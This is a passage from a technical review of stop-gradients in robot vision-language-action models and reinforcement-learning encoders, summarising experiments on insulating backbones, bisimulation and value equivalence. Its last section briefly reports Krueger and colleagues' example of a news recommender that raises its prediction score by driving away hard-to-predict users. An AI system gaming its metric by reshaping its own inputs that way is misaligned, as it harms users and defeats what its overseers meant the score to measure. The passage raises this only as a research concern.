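Here $Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys, and the mask $A$ rules out forbidden pairs by giving them a score of minus infinity. With $V$ for the values, the two networks read

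$$E_b = P_{bb}V_b, \qquad E_a = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa}V_a$$

Each layer therefore has one stop-gradient on the backbone's keys and another on its values. Suppose the action module gives two backbone vectors weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their values are 1 and 3. It receives $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.4$. If a larger number would reduce the flow-matching loss, then without the stop-gradients the gradient could raise the values, or it could shift weight to the second vector by changing either the keys or the action module's query. Insulation blocks the changes to the values and keys, so only the query can change. Blocking the values alone would still let the loss change the keys.

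Choghari and colleagues, whose two-armed robot model uses insulation, show why these two blocks are enough. The flow-matching loss depends only on the action module's outputs. Those outputs depend on the backbone only through its keys and values, which the stop-gradients treat as constants at every layer. The backbone therefore receives exactly zero gradient from this loss.

The mask also prevents the action module and the action tokens from attending to each other. Without it, the module could copy the right movement from the tokens during training, then fail when the tokens were absent. Because the flow-matching loss and the token loss train separate weights, Driess and colleagues don't need to tune the balance between the two losses.

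They say that the block makes sense "if and only if" the backbone also learns to predict actions. The later experiments bear this out.

### The original results

Driess and colleagues tested their method on real robots, running each policy for ten episodes per task. In one task, set in a room that was not in the training data, the robot had to open a kitchen drawer, put the requested objects inside and close it. The insulated model did best. An otherwise identical model without the stop-gradient had trouble following the instructions, as did π0. In another scene, π0 was told to clear away a spoon and picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

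Freezing the backbone gave 0% success. The backbone had never trained on robot data, and its features evidently lacked the information the movements required. The frozen DINOv3 encoder worked well for lifting cubes, so this isn't true of every pretrained network, but the result has held up for vision-language models. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, also report that freezing consistently performed poorly.

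When clearing a table, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance. But the two models differ in at least three ways: π0 has no stop-gradient, has no action tokens, and trained only on robot data, whereas the insulated model also trained on ordinary images and text. The tokens probably account for most of the gain, because the insulated model learned about as quickly as π0-FAST, which learns from tokens alone and also trained only on robot data. Training on both kinds of output takes about 20% more computation, but the faster learning saves more than that.

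On DROID, a set of table-top tasks with a real robot arm, the insulated model scored 0.55 ± 0.09, π0 scored 0.49 ± 0.09 and π0-FAST scored 0.45 ± 0.09. The margins overlap, so this test doesn't clearly show which of the three is best. On LIBERO's long simulated tasks, the insulated model succeeded 85.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for OpenVLA-OFT, which predicts continuous movements without flow matching.

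The fairest test of the block is a comparison with an otherwise identical model that lacked it. The model without the block did badly on the drawer task, but it cleared the table well when trained on data from a single type of robot. When trained on data from many types of robot, it completed less of the table task than the model with the block.

Adding ordinary vision-language data to the training gave much of the same benefit without blocking gradients. Driess and colleagues mixed in image captions, questions about pictures and object-finding exercises. The model could then follow instructions well even though the action module's gradients still reached the vision-language model. The added data was particularly important for handling unfamiliar objects. It is therefore an easy alternative to blocking gradients, though most later systems do both.

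Neither guarantees that a robot will follow its instructions. Driess and colleagues found that their model still ignored some instructions, probably because the scene alone often predicts what the demonstrator did. A stop-gradient can't remove that shortcut, because it comes from the training data. Wulff and Cangelosi changed the instructions given to π0.5, a later Physical Intelligence model. Its predicted movements changed a lot when they reversed a direction or deleted the instruction, but comparatively little when they named an object that wasn't in the scene.

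### Who insulates the backbone

The practice has spread, although π0.5 is often wrongly counted as an example. According to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), π0.5 first trained its backbone on action tokens, then added the action module and trained both without blocking the gradient. A later variant of π0.5 and its successor, π0.6, introduced the block. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) kept the block between a backbone of 4 billion weights and an action module of 860 million, because the token loss is comparatively stable.

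In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied robots that handle beakers and heaters in simulated laboratories. They trained a backbone on action tokens before attaching an insulated action module. *MolmoAct2* (2026) similarly trains its backbone on action tokens for 200,000 steps before adding the action module, because learning the tokens and the continuous movements together from the start makes training harder.

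Other designs keep the gradient and use different methods to protect the backbone. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) limits which parts of the backbone's internal state the action module can read, but lets the module's gradient update the backbone. *AEGIS* (2026) stores a mean and variance for each layer of the original backbone as an anchor for fine-tuning, and uses the stop-gradient as a baseline.

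### Blocking a different loss

In *Wiring Matters*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent result in favour of a stop-gradient, which concerns an extra loss. They added a head that predicts where the robot's gripper will next touch something, as a heat map over the camera image. The labels needed no manual annotation because the simulator records every contact. The head took the backbone's features as input and passed some of its own features to the action module. The table gives success rates on LIBERO, and its last column covers the group of tasks that depends most on understanding the instruction.

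| Setup | Average | Instruction-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No extra head | 93.1% | 90.6% |
| Head's gradient reaches the backbone | 85.5% | 62.0% |
| Head's gradient blocked, connection starts at zero | 93.6% | 93.4% |
| Head's gradient blocked, connection starts at random weights | 96.2% | 96.2% |

The gap between 96.2% and 85.5% overstates the effect of the block, because 2.6 points of the best score come from how the connection starts. An and colleagues also measured the unblocked version in a preliminary configuration, and they trained each version only once. The weaker blocked version still beats the unblocked one by 8 points, a large difference on this benchmark.

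The model trained without gradient blocking still succeeded every time on tasks that mainly require recognising one object, but it failed on many tasks where only the instruction identifies the right target. Driess and colleagues saw the same kind of failure.

This experiment does not support insulating the backbone from the action module, though. In all four setups, the flow-matching loss trained the whole backbone, without any action tokens, and the model with no extra head still reached 93.1%. The experiment shows that a badly matched gradient can harm a backbone's language understanding and that a stop-gradient prevents this, but not that the action module's gradient is badly matched.

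### Robots that did better with the gradient connected

The robotics company X Square Robot changed its approach between two models. *Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space* (2025) reports that learning actions disturbed the original backbone and weakened instruction-following. To address this, the company froze the backbone while the action module trained, then trained both together. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) instead recommends training both together from the start. It compares four training methods on five real-robot tasks, giving each method the same vision-language data and 70,000 steps.

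| Training | Do action tokens train the backbone? | Does flow matching train the backbone? | Task progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | Yes | Yes | 57.0% |
| Insulated, then coupled | Yes | Only later | 49.6% |
| Coupled, no tokens | No | Yes | 36.6% |
| Insulated | Yes | No | 31.9% |

Blocking the gradient lowered performance by 25 points and only marginally improved the model's score on questions about images. The flow-matching loss also fell more slowly and ended higher, which suggests that the action module couldn't extract the information it needed from the backbone's features.

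This is surprising because, after early training, flow matching contributed only about 5% of the update to the backbone, and the rest came from the token and vision-language losses. Removing the block partway through training recovered most of the lost progress, so the flow-matching gradient seems to have mattered well beyond the first noisy steps. Action tokens are coarse, and this small gradient may supply the detail that precise movement needs.

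Insulation also doesn't protect the backbone from damage by the action-token loss. In pilot runs for Wall-OSS-0.5, this loss itself lowered the backbone's scores on questions about images from robots' cameras. More training data about such images counteracted the drop, but the final model still scored 15 points below the original backbone on a general test of questions about photographs. It scored 21.8 points above the original at locating objects for the robot to handle. An insulated model receives the same token loss, which would tend to lower its scores too.

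Allshire and colleagues found that how the action module connects to the vision-language model can matter more than whether the module's gradients are blocked. They connected an action module of 42 million weights to a vision-language model of 4 billion in three ways. They then tested them on a real robot, which threw bottles into a bin, loaded a dish rack and turned mugs upright, with 50 trials per task.

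| Connection | What trains the backbone | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Action module attends to the backbone's features | Action module's gradient | 11.7% |
| The same, insulated | Action tokens | 32.6% |
| Features compressed into eight vectors | Action module's gradient | 61.4% |

In the best version, the eight vectors control the scales and shifts inside the action module's layers, a method called adaptive layer normalisation. The result shows that an action module's gradient does not necessarily ruin a backbone. Allshire and colleagues did not test the compressed connection with a block, so the result doesn't show that blocking is harmful. The top two rows are consistent with the findings of Driess and colleagues, since insulation plus tokens did better than the action module's gradient alone through the same kind of connection.

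These tasks may also need little of the knowledge in a pretrained vision-language model, since a policy built on DINOv3 without one reached 67.5%. If so, insulating that knowledge would make little difference to the results.

### Separating the block from the action tokens

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026), Hancock, Li and colleagues independently varied whether the action module's gradient reaches the backbone and whether the backbone learns to predict action tokens, which gave four conditions. In all four, they trained the backbone on questions about images and short written explanations of driving decisions.

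The main experiments were in driving. A backbone of 2 billion weights reads the camera images, and an action module predicts acceleration and steering for the next 6.4 seconds. Hancock and colleagues trained the four conditions under three schedules, each with 300,000 steps in total:

- Both parts train together from the start.
- The backbone trains alone for 100,000 steps, then a new action module joins it.
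- The action module trains alone for 100,000 steps on a frozen backbone, then both train.

The first test compared predicted paths with recorded ones. Without action tokens, coupling cut the average error by 26% on ordinary scenes and 24% on unusual ones when both parts trained from the start. With tokens, the coupled and insulated versions were almost equal, though the insulated one was slightly better on ordinary scenes. The pattern was broadly the same under every training schedule. A backbone seems to need some direct training on actions, which either the tokens or the gradient can provide.

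Predicting a recorded path is easier than driving, where each small mistake changes the car's later inputs. Hancock and colleagues therefore had each model drive five times through each of 827 simulated scenes. The table gives the average share of the route completed and the share of drives with an at-fault collision.

| Schedule | Action tokens | Progress, insulated | Progress, coupled | At-fault collisions, insulated | At-fault collisions, coupled |
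|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | Yes | 0.600 | 0.703 | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| Together | No | 0.425 | 0.601 | 18.7% | 12.7% |
| Backbone first | Yes | 0.648 | 0.646 | 7.6% | 11.7% |
| Backbone first | No | 0.555 | 0.587 | 14.1% | 10.6% |
| Action module first | Yes | 0.597 | 0.625 | 6.1% | 9.7% |
| Action module first | No | 0.538 | 0.604 | 18.2% | 13.9% |

When both parts trained together, coupling raised progress by about 17% with tokens and 41% without them. With tokens, the predicted paths had looked equally good whether or not the parts were coupled, so a team that checked only prediction error would have concluded that blocking the gradients did no harm.

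The collision figures are less favourable to coupling. Coupled cars caused fewer collisions than insulated cars under every schedule without tokens, but more with tokens, and the difference was large when one part had trained first. Distance driven doesn't explain the backbone-first result, since the insulated and coupled cars both averaged about 129 metres. The insulated model with tokens and a backbone trained first left the road or caused a collision in 20.3% of drives, the lowest rate of all twelve models. The rate was 22.6% for the model that made the most progress.

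Insulation did not reliably protect the written explanations. When both parts trained together with tokens, an automatic judge passed 64.7% of the insulated model's explanations and 64.9% of the coupled model's. Without tokens, the coupled model did better on ordinary scenes, 63.5% to 56.6%, but that advantage disappeared under the other training schedules. Driving explanations test only a small part of a vision-language model's knowledge, so they could have missed broader damage.

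Hancock and colleagues repeated the simplest schedule in simulation with two robot models, MolmoAct2 and a rebuilt version of π0.5. The robots tried to stack blocks, put food in a bowl and place a sponge on a pan, with 50 attempts at each task.

| Condition | π0.5 rebuilt | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|
| Insulated, with tokens | 19.5% | 22.0% |
| Coupled, with tokens | 30.7% | 24.3% |
| Insulated, no tokens | 10.3% | 14.5% |
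| Coupled, no tokens | 32.9% | 36.5% |

Coupling helped in every pairing, though by only 2.3 points for MolmoAct2 with tokens. Insulation without tokens again performed worst. Hancock and colleagues list two recent driving models, Qwen-Drive-1.0 and UniDriveVLA, that freeze or insulate the backbone without teaching it action tokens.

All these results come from one training run per condition, which took roughly 15,000 GPU-hours for each driving model. The confidence intervals for prediction error account for the choice of test scenes but not for variation between training runs. Small gaps, such as 0.648 against 0.646, could easily reverse in another run. The gap of 0.176 in progress without tokens is much harder to dismiss, because the difference was in the same direction across schedules and in both robot models.

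### Reconciling the results

The experiments all show that the backbone has to learn about actions somehow. A frozen backbone failed completely in tests by Driess and colleagues, and an insulated one without tokens did worst of the four conditions in every closed-loop comparison by Hancock and colleagues. Researchers disagree about whether the action module's gradient adds anything once tokens are in use.

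Whether the action module should train the backbone depends partly on how good the action tokens are. In Hancock and colleagues' robot tests, adding FAST tokens to a coupled model lowered its progress slightly in one case and by 12 points in the other. In the Wall-OSS-0.5 comparison, adding tokens to a coupled model raised progress by 20 points. Wall-OSS-0.5 uses a learned tokeniser that aligns movements with visual features. In a separate test, this tokeniser raised average progress to 48.1%, from 29.3% with FAST. Driess and colleagues found that FAST, in turn, taught the backbone better than dividing each movement into bins. Poor tokens are a weak substitute for the action module's gradient, and even good ones don't fully replace it, since Wall-OSS-0.5 still lost 25 points under insulation.

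The order of training matters too. Coupling's advantage with tokens disappeared when the backbone was trained first, and LabVLA and MolmoAct2 both use insulation in that order. The released MolmoAct2, trained this way, reached 32.9% on the robot tasks after a short adaptation, while the insulated version trained all at once reached 22.0%. Other differences in training could explain part of that gap, but a backbone that already predicts actions probably has less to learn from the action module.

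The evidence is mixed on the original explanation for the damage, which was that the action module starts out untrained. If its random weights were the main problem, coupling should do worst when both parts start training together and best after the action module has had time to train. In the driving tests with tokens, coupling instead had a larger advantage when both parts started together (0.103) than after the action module had trained (0.028). The schedules also give the two parts different numbers of updates, so this isn't a clean test. *APT* (2026) found that pretraining the action module improved how well robots generalised to new instructions, in more than one architecture. Training the action module first may therefore protect language understanding even where it does little for driving.

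The gradient's noise may matter as well as its source. Allshire and colleagues reduced the noise by training the action module on eight noisy copies of each movement and averaging the gradients before they reached the backbone. This added only about 1.5% to the time per step, because the backbone ran only once for all eight copies.

The most important difference may be what the tests measured. Driess and colleagues tested whether a robot would pick the requested object from several in an unfamiliar room, and found that the gradient did harm. Hancock and colleagues used one fixed instruction for each robot scene, so their robots could succeed without distinguishing between instructions. Such a test can miss a lot, as An and colleagues' unblocked model scored 100% on one group of tasks but only 62% on the group where language mattered most.

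Vision-language data narrows the difference further. It was present in the Wall-OSS-0.5 and Hancock comparisons, and it allowed Driess and colleagues' coupled model to follow instructions. When such data is plentiful, the evidence favours coupling for task performance. The case for insulation is stronger when the data is scarce and the robot will face new instructions, provided that the backbone still learns from action tokens. No experiment has varied the amount of vision-language data, the gradient block and the novelty of the instructions together, so this conclusion relies on comparing quite different robots.

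### When reward comes later

Imitation limits a robot to roughly what its demonstrators could do, so some researchers train these models further by reinforcement learning. Flow matching makes this difficult because policy-gradient methods need the probability of the action the robot took, which is hard to compute for a model that produces movements by removing noise. *πRL* (2025) and *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) offer ways around the problem. The second paper starts from π0, whose original training did not block the action module's gradients from the vision-language model.

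Another method, RECAP, does not differentiate the reward. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes how a value function estimates how much better than expected each action turned out, and the policy receives that estimate as an extra input. The policy learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and expert corrections. On the hardest of its tasks, which include folding laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled the rate of work and roughly halved failures. Since the policy still learns to predict recorded actions, a designer could leave the stop-gradient where it was.

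π0.7 is a clear case of insulation kept alongside reinforcement learning. Ai and colleagues trained it partly on episodes recorded by robots that had already learned from reward. They labelled the episodes for speed, quality and mistakes, so that an operator could later ask for fast, careful work. The stop-gradient stayed in place, but the backbone learned to predict the actions in those episodes as tokens.

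Keeping the block during direct training on reward would be a bigger step, because reward would then change only the action module. The backbone would learn nothing new about actions unless token training continued alongside. This might do little harm if the backbone had already learned from many hours of robot data. Hancock and colleagues' results can't show whether it would, because the team trained by imitation and attached new action modules to backbones trained on little or no robot data. No one seems to have directly compared the same robot trained on reward with and without the block.

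## What does an encoder miss when the task does not train it?

Some of the insulated robot models did worse than coupled ones, apparently because their backbones lacked details needed for precise movement. Any encoder that learns without the task's gradient can have this problem, which is the main objection to blocking that gradient. A label-free loss contains no information about which parts of an image matter for the task. An encoder that can't represent everything will keep whatever reduces its own loss most, usually features that are large or vary a lot.

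### A ball and a background

Suppose an observation consists of two independent numbers that both average zero. One is the brightness of the background, with variance 1, and the other is the position of a ball, with variance 0.01. The reward equals the ball's position. A linear autoencoder must compress both numbers into a single latent number, and a second network predicts the reward from that latent. The table gives the lowest average squared error for each possible latent.

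| What the latent holds | Reconstruction error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ball only | 1 | 0 |
| Both (needs two numbers) | 0 | 0 |

The autoencoder encodes the background but not the ball, because omitting the ball raises its reconstruction loss by only 0.01. Its encoding then contains nothing that helps predict reward, so the reward predictor can only output the average. An encoder trained on reward keeps the ball and discards the background.

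If the latent has two numbers, the autoencoder keeps both the background and the ball, and the objection no longer applies. How much blocking hurts therefore depends on the size of the latent and on how many things vary more than the one that matters. With ten independent background values, each with a variance of 1, the autoencoder would need eleven numbers before it kept the ball, while a reward-trained encoder would still need one.

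Adding the two losses together doesn't necessarily make the encoder keep the ball. If training minimises the reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the reward error, a latent that holds the background has a loss of $0.01 + 0.01\lambda$ and one that holds the ball has a loss of 1. Holding the ball gives the lower loss only if $\lambda$ is above 99.

### Video Pinball

The best-known real example comes from DreamerV2, which Hafner and colleagues compared with four model-free agents on 55 Atari games. DreamerV2 did about as well or better on most of them, but worse on Video Pinball. They suggest that the reconstruction loss did little to train the encoder to represent the ball, because the ball occupies a single pixel.

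A rough calculation shows how small the incentive is. DreamerV2 receives frames of 64 by 64 pixels, and its image loss is half the squared error, summed over all 4,096 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, leaving out a one-pixel white ball on a black background adds 0.5 to the loss. Getting the brightness of 400 pixels wrong by 0.1, which a player would barely notice, adds 2.

DreamerV2's latent had more than enough capacity to encode the ball's position. It consists of 32 choices among 32 options each, or 160 bits, and the position of one pixel among 4,096 takes only 12. But the loss also penalises any information in the latent that the model could not predict in advance, so the encoder can leave the ball out if including it doesn't reduce the image error by enough to outweigh that penalty.

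Hafner and colleagues did not test their explanation. DreamerV2's encoder was already receiving the reward-prediction gradient, and scoring in pinball depends on the ball. If the encoder did fail to represent the ball, the reward gradient was too weak to correct this, as in the toy example with a small $\lambda$. Shrinking the frames from 84 by 84 pixels may also have dimmed the ball before the encoder received it. The Video Pinball result is therefore evidence that reconstruction can neglect small objects, but it does not show that connecting the reward gradient solves the problem.

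### Moving backgrounds

In most simulated benchmarks the background is plain, so nearly everything that changes on screen matters to the task. A camera on a real car mostly records things irrelevant to driving, such as clouds and buildings. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) tested agents on simulated control tasks in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, using three kinds of background: plain, filled with drifting coloured circles, and filled with ordinary videos. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), trains the encoder on a loss that includes reward. They compared it with SLAC, a strong agent that learns by reconstructing images, and with versions of their agent that used a reconstruction or contrastive loss instead.

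SLAC generally did best on plain backgrounds. With the moving circles, DBC held steady while the other agents began to decline, and with videos DBC did much better than the others.

Another test used a highway built in the CARLA driving simulator, with a view from five cameras. After 100,000 training steps, DBC drove 179 metres on average. SAC, which trained its encoder on reward alone, averaged 123 metres, and DeepMDP, which learns to predict reward and the next latent, averaged 107. In this test, the versions with a label-free reconstruction or contrastive loss did worse than plain SAC. DeepMDP's crashes were milder than DBC's. Each agent had only three training runs.

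The critic's gradient also trains DBC's encoder, so DBC's results don't isolate the effect of its own loss. The reconstruction version shared the rest of the design, so it presumably received the critic's gradient too, and it still failed.

Contrastive learning, which needs no labels, doesn't always fail against a moving background. In later driving-video tests by Burchi and Timofte, the contrastive agent TPC scored far higher than DreamerV3. Zhang and colleagues explain their own contrastive agent's results by arguing that a loss for predicting the future captures everything predictable, and that much of a video is predictable.

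### Bisimulation: keep only what affects reward

The rival principle is that an encoder should discard everything that doesn't affect current or future reward. Bisimulation makes this exact. Two situations are bisimilar if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups of bisimilar situations.

An exact match is too strict for real images, so researchers use a distance instead:

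$$d(s_i,s_j) = \max_a \Big[(1-c)\,\big|R^a_i - R^a_j\big| + c\,W_1\big(P^a_i, P^a_j; d\big)\Big]$$

Here $R^a_i$ is the reward for action $a$ in situation $s_i$, $P^a_i$ is the distribution over the next situation, and $c$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest possible total of probability moved multiplied by the distance $d$ it moves, when reshaping one distribution into the other. The definition is recursive because $d$ appears on both sides.

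Suppose a ball is about to hit a target in one frame and about to miss it in another, and no action can change either outcome. Neither frame brings a reward. In the next frame, the hit brings a reward of 1 and the miss brings 0, and then both games end. With $c = 0.9$, the distance between the two later frames is $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, so the distance between the two earlier frames is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Two frames that differ only in the colour of the sky are at distance 0, however many pixels differ, because the sky never affects the reward.

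DBC trains the encoder so that distances between latents match an approximate version of this distance. It draws pairs of stored situations and minimises

$$\Big(\|z_i - z_j\|_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot|\bar z_i,a_i),\, \hat P(\cdot|\bar z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

The latents $\bar z$ have a stop-gradient, and $\hat P$ is a learned model that predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next latent. $W_2$ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance with a simple formula for Gaussians. DBC uses the actions the agent took instead of searching for the action that separates two situations most. If two rewards are 1 and 0.4, the predicted next latents are 2 apart and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target distance is $0.6 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.4$, so latents that are 3 apart should move closer together.

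Zhang and colleagues also prove that if the agent merges situations within $\epsilon$ of each other, its estimate of the best possible return is off by at most $2\epsilon/((1-\gamma)(1-c))$. With $\gamma = c = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, this bound is 0.2.

The target includes reward, so this is a task loss, and a fully detached encoder couldn't use it. The loss also works poorly when rewards are sparse. If an agent has never received a reward, the target distance between every pair of situations it has experienced is 0, and an encoder that gives every image the same latent fits these targets perfectly.

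Information that the encoder discarded can become important when the reward changes. Zhang and colleagues prove that the latent stays sufficient for a new reward if everything that affects the new reward also affected the old one. They trained an encoder on a walking task, froze it, and successfully trained new policies on it for standing and running. They say the same encoder would not work for picking up objects, because objects have no effect on a reward for walking.

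A second problem appeared when *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) trained bisimulation features in a maze with irrelevant noise added to the observations. The features picked up noise that was correlated from one moment to the next. The paper attributes this to the model inside the loss that predicts the next latent, which can lower its error by tracking anything predictable. Background videos are also correlated over time, so DBC's success with them may not extend to every kind of distraction.

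### Value equivalence: a model that is right only where it counts

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to models of the environment. An agent that plans with a model uses it to update value estimates. For a policy $\pi$ and a value function $v$, the update is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

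where $\pi$ chooses the action $a$ and the model supplies the reward and the next situation $s'$. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same update for every combination of the two.

Suppose a door leads to a left or right room with equal probability, both rooms are worth 5, and passing through brings no reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of standing at the door is 4.5. A model in which the door always leads to the left room also gives 4.5, so it is value equivalent to the true dynamics even though it is wrong about where the door leads. If a new task makes the left room worth 10 and the right room worth 0, the true value is still 4.5, but the model gives 9.

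The advantage of a value-equivalent model again depends on capacity. Grimm and colleagues trained models on the same random experience in three small environments, either to predict what happens next as accurately as possible or to be value equivalent. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, particularly when model size was most restricted. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the benefit as being free to ignore parts of the environment that are unrelated to the task.

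The range of acceptable models shrinks as the policies and value functions become more varied. With $|S|$ situations, $|A|$ actions, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent value functions, the set of value-equivalent models has at most $|S|(|S||A| - mk)$ dimensions. For ten situations, four actions and four policies, the limit is 360 with one value function, 200 with five and 0 with ten, at which point only the true model remains. An encoder that learns from enough different tasks should therefore keep most of what a good label-free encoder keeps. Grimm and colleagues leave open whether their loss could also train an encoder, but they count MuZero, which trains its encoder and model together, as an application of the principle.

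### Does reward improve a vision encoder?

Training a model to answer questions about photographs is probably the closest current practice comes to training on many tasks at once. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* first trained a vision encoder and a language model together on 3.2 million examples. It then trained them on 20,000 more questions with either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to produce a good answer, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches it to prefer the good answer to a bad one. The paper treats DPO as a form of reinforcement learning.

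Probes on the resulting visual features classified ImageNet photographs more accurately after DPO than after SFT (50.5% versus 48.5% with one encoder). GRPO, which uses explicit rewards, had a similar advantage over SFT in a different model (53.9% versus 52.0%). The gradients that reached the encoder were strongest in the parts of the image that the question was about, and this pattern was sharper with DPO.

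The paper then froze each encoder and trained a new language model on it. The table gives scores on 16 sets of questions and on the subset that requires reading text and charts. "After" means after the whole recipe, which ends with DPO.

| Encoder | All questions, before → after | Text and charts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 | 52.4 → 55.6 | 46.6 → 53.9 |
| CLIP | 46.3 → 49.5 | 35.1 → 37.8 |
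| DINOv2 | 40.9 → 43.6 | 17.6 → 18.7 |
| MAE | 36.8 → 39.7 | 17.3 → 18.2 |

Every encoder improved, which is evidence that a task gradient can help perception. Reinforcement learning accounts for the smaller part of the improvement. SigLIP2 reached 54.6 when the recipe ended with SFT, so about two thirds of its gain came without DPO. The DPO model also learned from two answers per question, while the SFT model learned from one. More training did not always help. One DPO model averaged 61.0 with 20,000 examples but 54.7 with 150,000 and the same settings.

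The last two rows also show what label-free encoders can lack. DINOv2, with a billion weights, scored half as well as the much smaller CLIP on text and charts. Letters take up little of most photographs, and a loss that matches views of the same image gives them no special importance. CLIP learned from captions, which often repeat words in the picture. This may explain the gap, but the encoders differ in too many other ways to prove it. Training the encoder with the task gradient did little to close the gap.

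Other studies trace most of the benefit of reinforcement learning to the layers that use visual features, not to the encoder that produces them. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) measured visual ability by counting only the questions that a model answered correctly with the image but incorrectly when a black rectangle replaced it. Overall accuracy rose after supervised training and again after reinforcement learning, but this visual score did not rise consistently. Freezing the middle or late layers of the language model during reinforcement learning removed most of the gain, while freezing the early layers, which handle simple recognition, had much less effect.

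*RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with agents in four environments. Increasing some layers' attention to the image, without changing any weights, reproduced part of the improvement from reinforcement learning. These findings are compatible with the two-point gains on ImageNet, since an encoder may improve slightly while the layers above it improve more.

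*EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) notes that tests of freezing the encoder give mixed results, but reports that training the encoder greatly improved its own model. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) found only small differences between frozen and trainable encoders when it trained models on perception and reasoning. These differences in results seem to depend largely on whether the encoder already represents what the task needs. According to *FineViT* (2026), a frozen encoder is good enough for general questions, but training it helps considerably with locating objects and reading charts.

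*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) tested this more directly with questions about diagrams. Training only the language model improved accuracy on every property tested, so the encoder's features already held useful information that the language model had not been using. Training the encoder as well consistently improved accuracy further only on a group of properties that the original encoder represented weakly. Robots may be an extreme case of this weakness, because their cameras record scenes unlike the photographs used in pretraining. In *VLM4VLA* (2026), freezing the vision encoder cut three robot models' scores on one simulated benchmark by 45% to 76%. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) found a 40% drop with the same training recipe.

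Task training can also make visual information harder to recover. *Predictive Regularization Against Visual Representation Degradation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) probed the visual features at each layer of several language models. The probes recognised objects less accurately from the middle layers' features than from the features that entered the model. As one model got better at answering questions during training, this accuracy kept falling. This shows that a model's answers can improve while its visual features become a worse record of the image. It doesn't show that reward damages encoders, because the training was supervised and the decline occurred inside the language model.

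### Designs between blocking and coupling

The most common compromise, used by MR.Q, lets the encoder learn from reward prediction but blocks the value and policy gradients. This avoids the moving targets of value learning and the incentive to make observations look better than they are. The encoder can still fail to represent a small object, because the reward loss has to favor that object over everything else the encoder could represent, and that loss provides little gradient when rewards are rare.

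A designer can also scale the task gradient by passing the policy

$$z_\alpha = \alpha z + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sg}(z)$$

The policy's input is unchanged, but only a fraction $\alpha$ of its gradient reaches the encoder. The encoder is detached when $\alpha$ is 0 and coupled when $\alpha$ is 1. A small $\alpha$ limits the damage from noisy gradients, but it also shrinks the useful part of the gradient by the same factor. In the ball example, the reward loss needs an effective weight above 99, so scaling it down makes the problem worse.

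A third option is to leave the main encoder detached and add a small second encoder that learns from the task. The policy takes $\mathrm{sg}(z)$ from the first and $u$ from the second as inputs. If ten background values vary, $u$ could represent the ball with a single number, while an encoder trained on reconstruction would represent it only with its eleventh. The second encoder could still learn shortcuts or keep adjusting to changing training targets, but it couldn't distort the first. If the agent computes any reward from its own perception, that reward should depend on $z$ alone, since training could push $u$ towards values that increase the reward.

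Wang and colleagues instead leave the task gradient connected and add a loss that protects the original features. A small network predicts the visual features that entered the language model from the degraded ones in the language model's middle layers, which penalises the model for losing them. This improved the models' answers as well. *SSL-R1* (Xie, Tonioni and colleagues, 2026) keeps reinforcement learning but computes the reward from the image itself, with no human labels, and reports gains on 13 visual benchmarks.

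The remaining compromises still train the encoder without reward, but they replace pixels with a better target. Predicting the next latent encourages the encoder to represent whatever changes predictably. If the background flickers at random while the ball moves slowly, the encoder will favour the ball, provided that something prevents collapse. This advantage shrinks when the background is a video, because video is also predictable.

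Training an encoder to predict which action came between two frames favours things the agent affects immediately. In a ball game, it favours the paddle, which moves at once, over the ball, which responds only when the paddle hits it. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) addresses this with action-bisimulation, which defines similarity by what the agent's actions can change, immediately or later, rather than by reward. It averages over possible actions, so it doesn't depend on a task or a policy. This training encourages the encoder to represent the ball, because moving the paddle now can change where the ball goes later, but not the clouds, which the agent can't affect.

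## Can reward still shape the encoder when its gradient is blocked?

A stop-gradient removes only one connection between reward and the encoder. Reward still trains the policy, and the policy determines which images the encoder learns from. Reward can also influence how often the encoder trains on each image and which of several trained encoders a researcher keeps.

### The policy chooses the training images

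In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes in an algorithm's future inputs caused by its own behaviour. Their main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away the users who are hardest to predict. The shift isn't always harmful. A collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes, and a reinforcement-learning agent is supposed to move towards rewarding situations.

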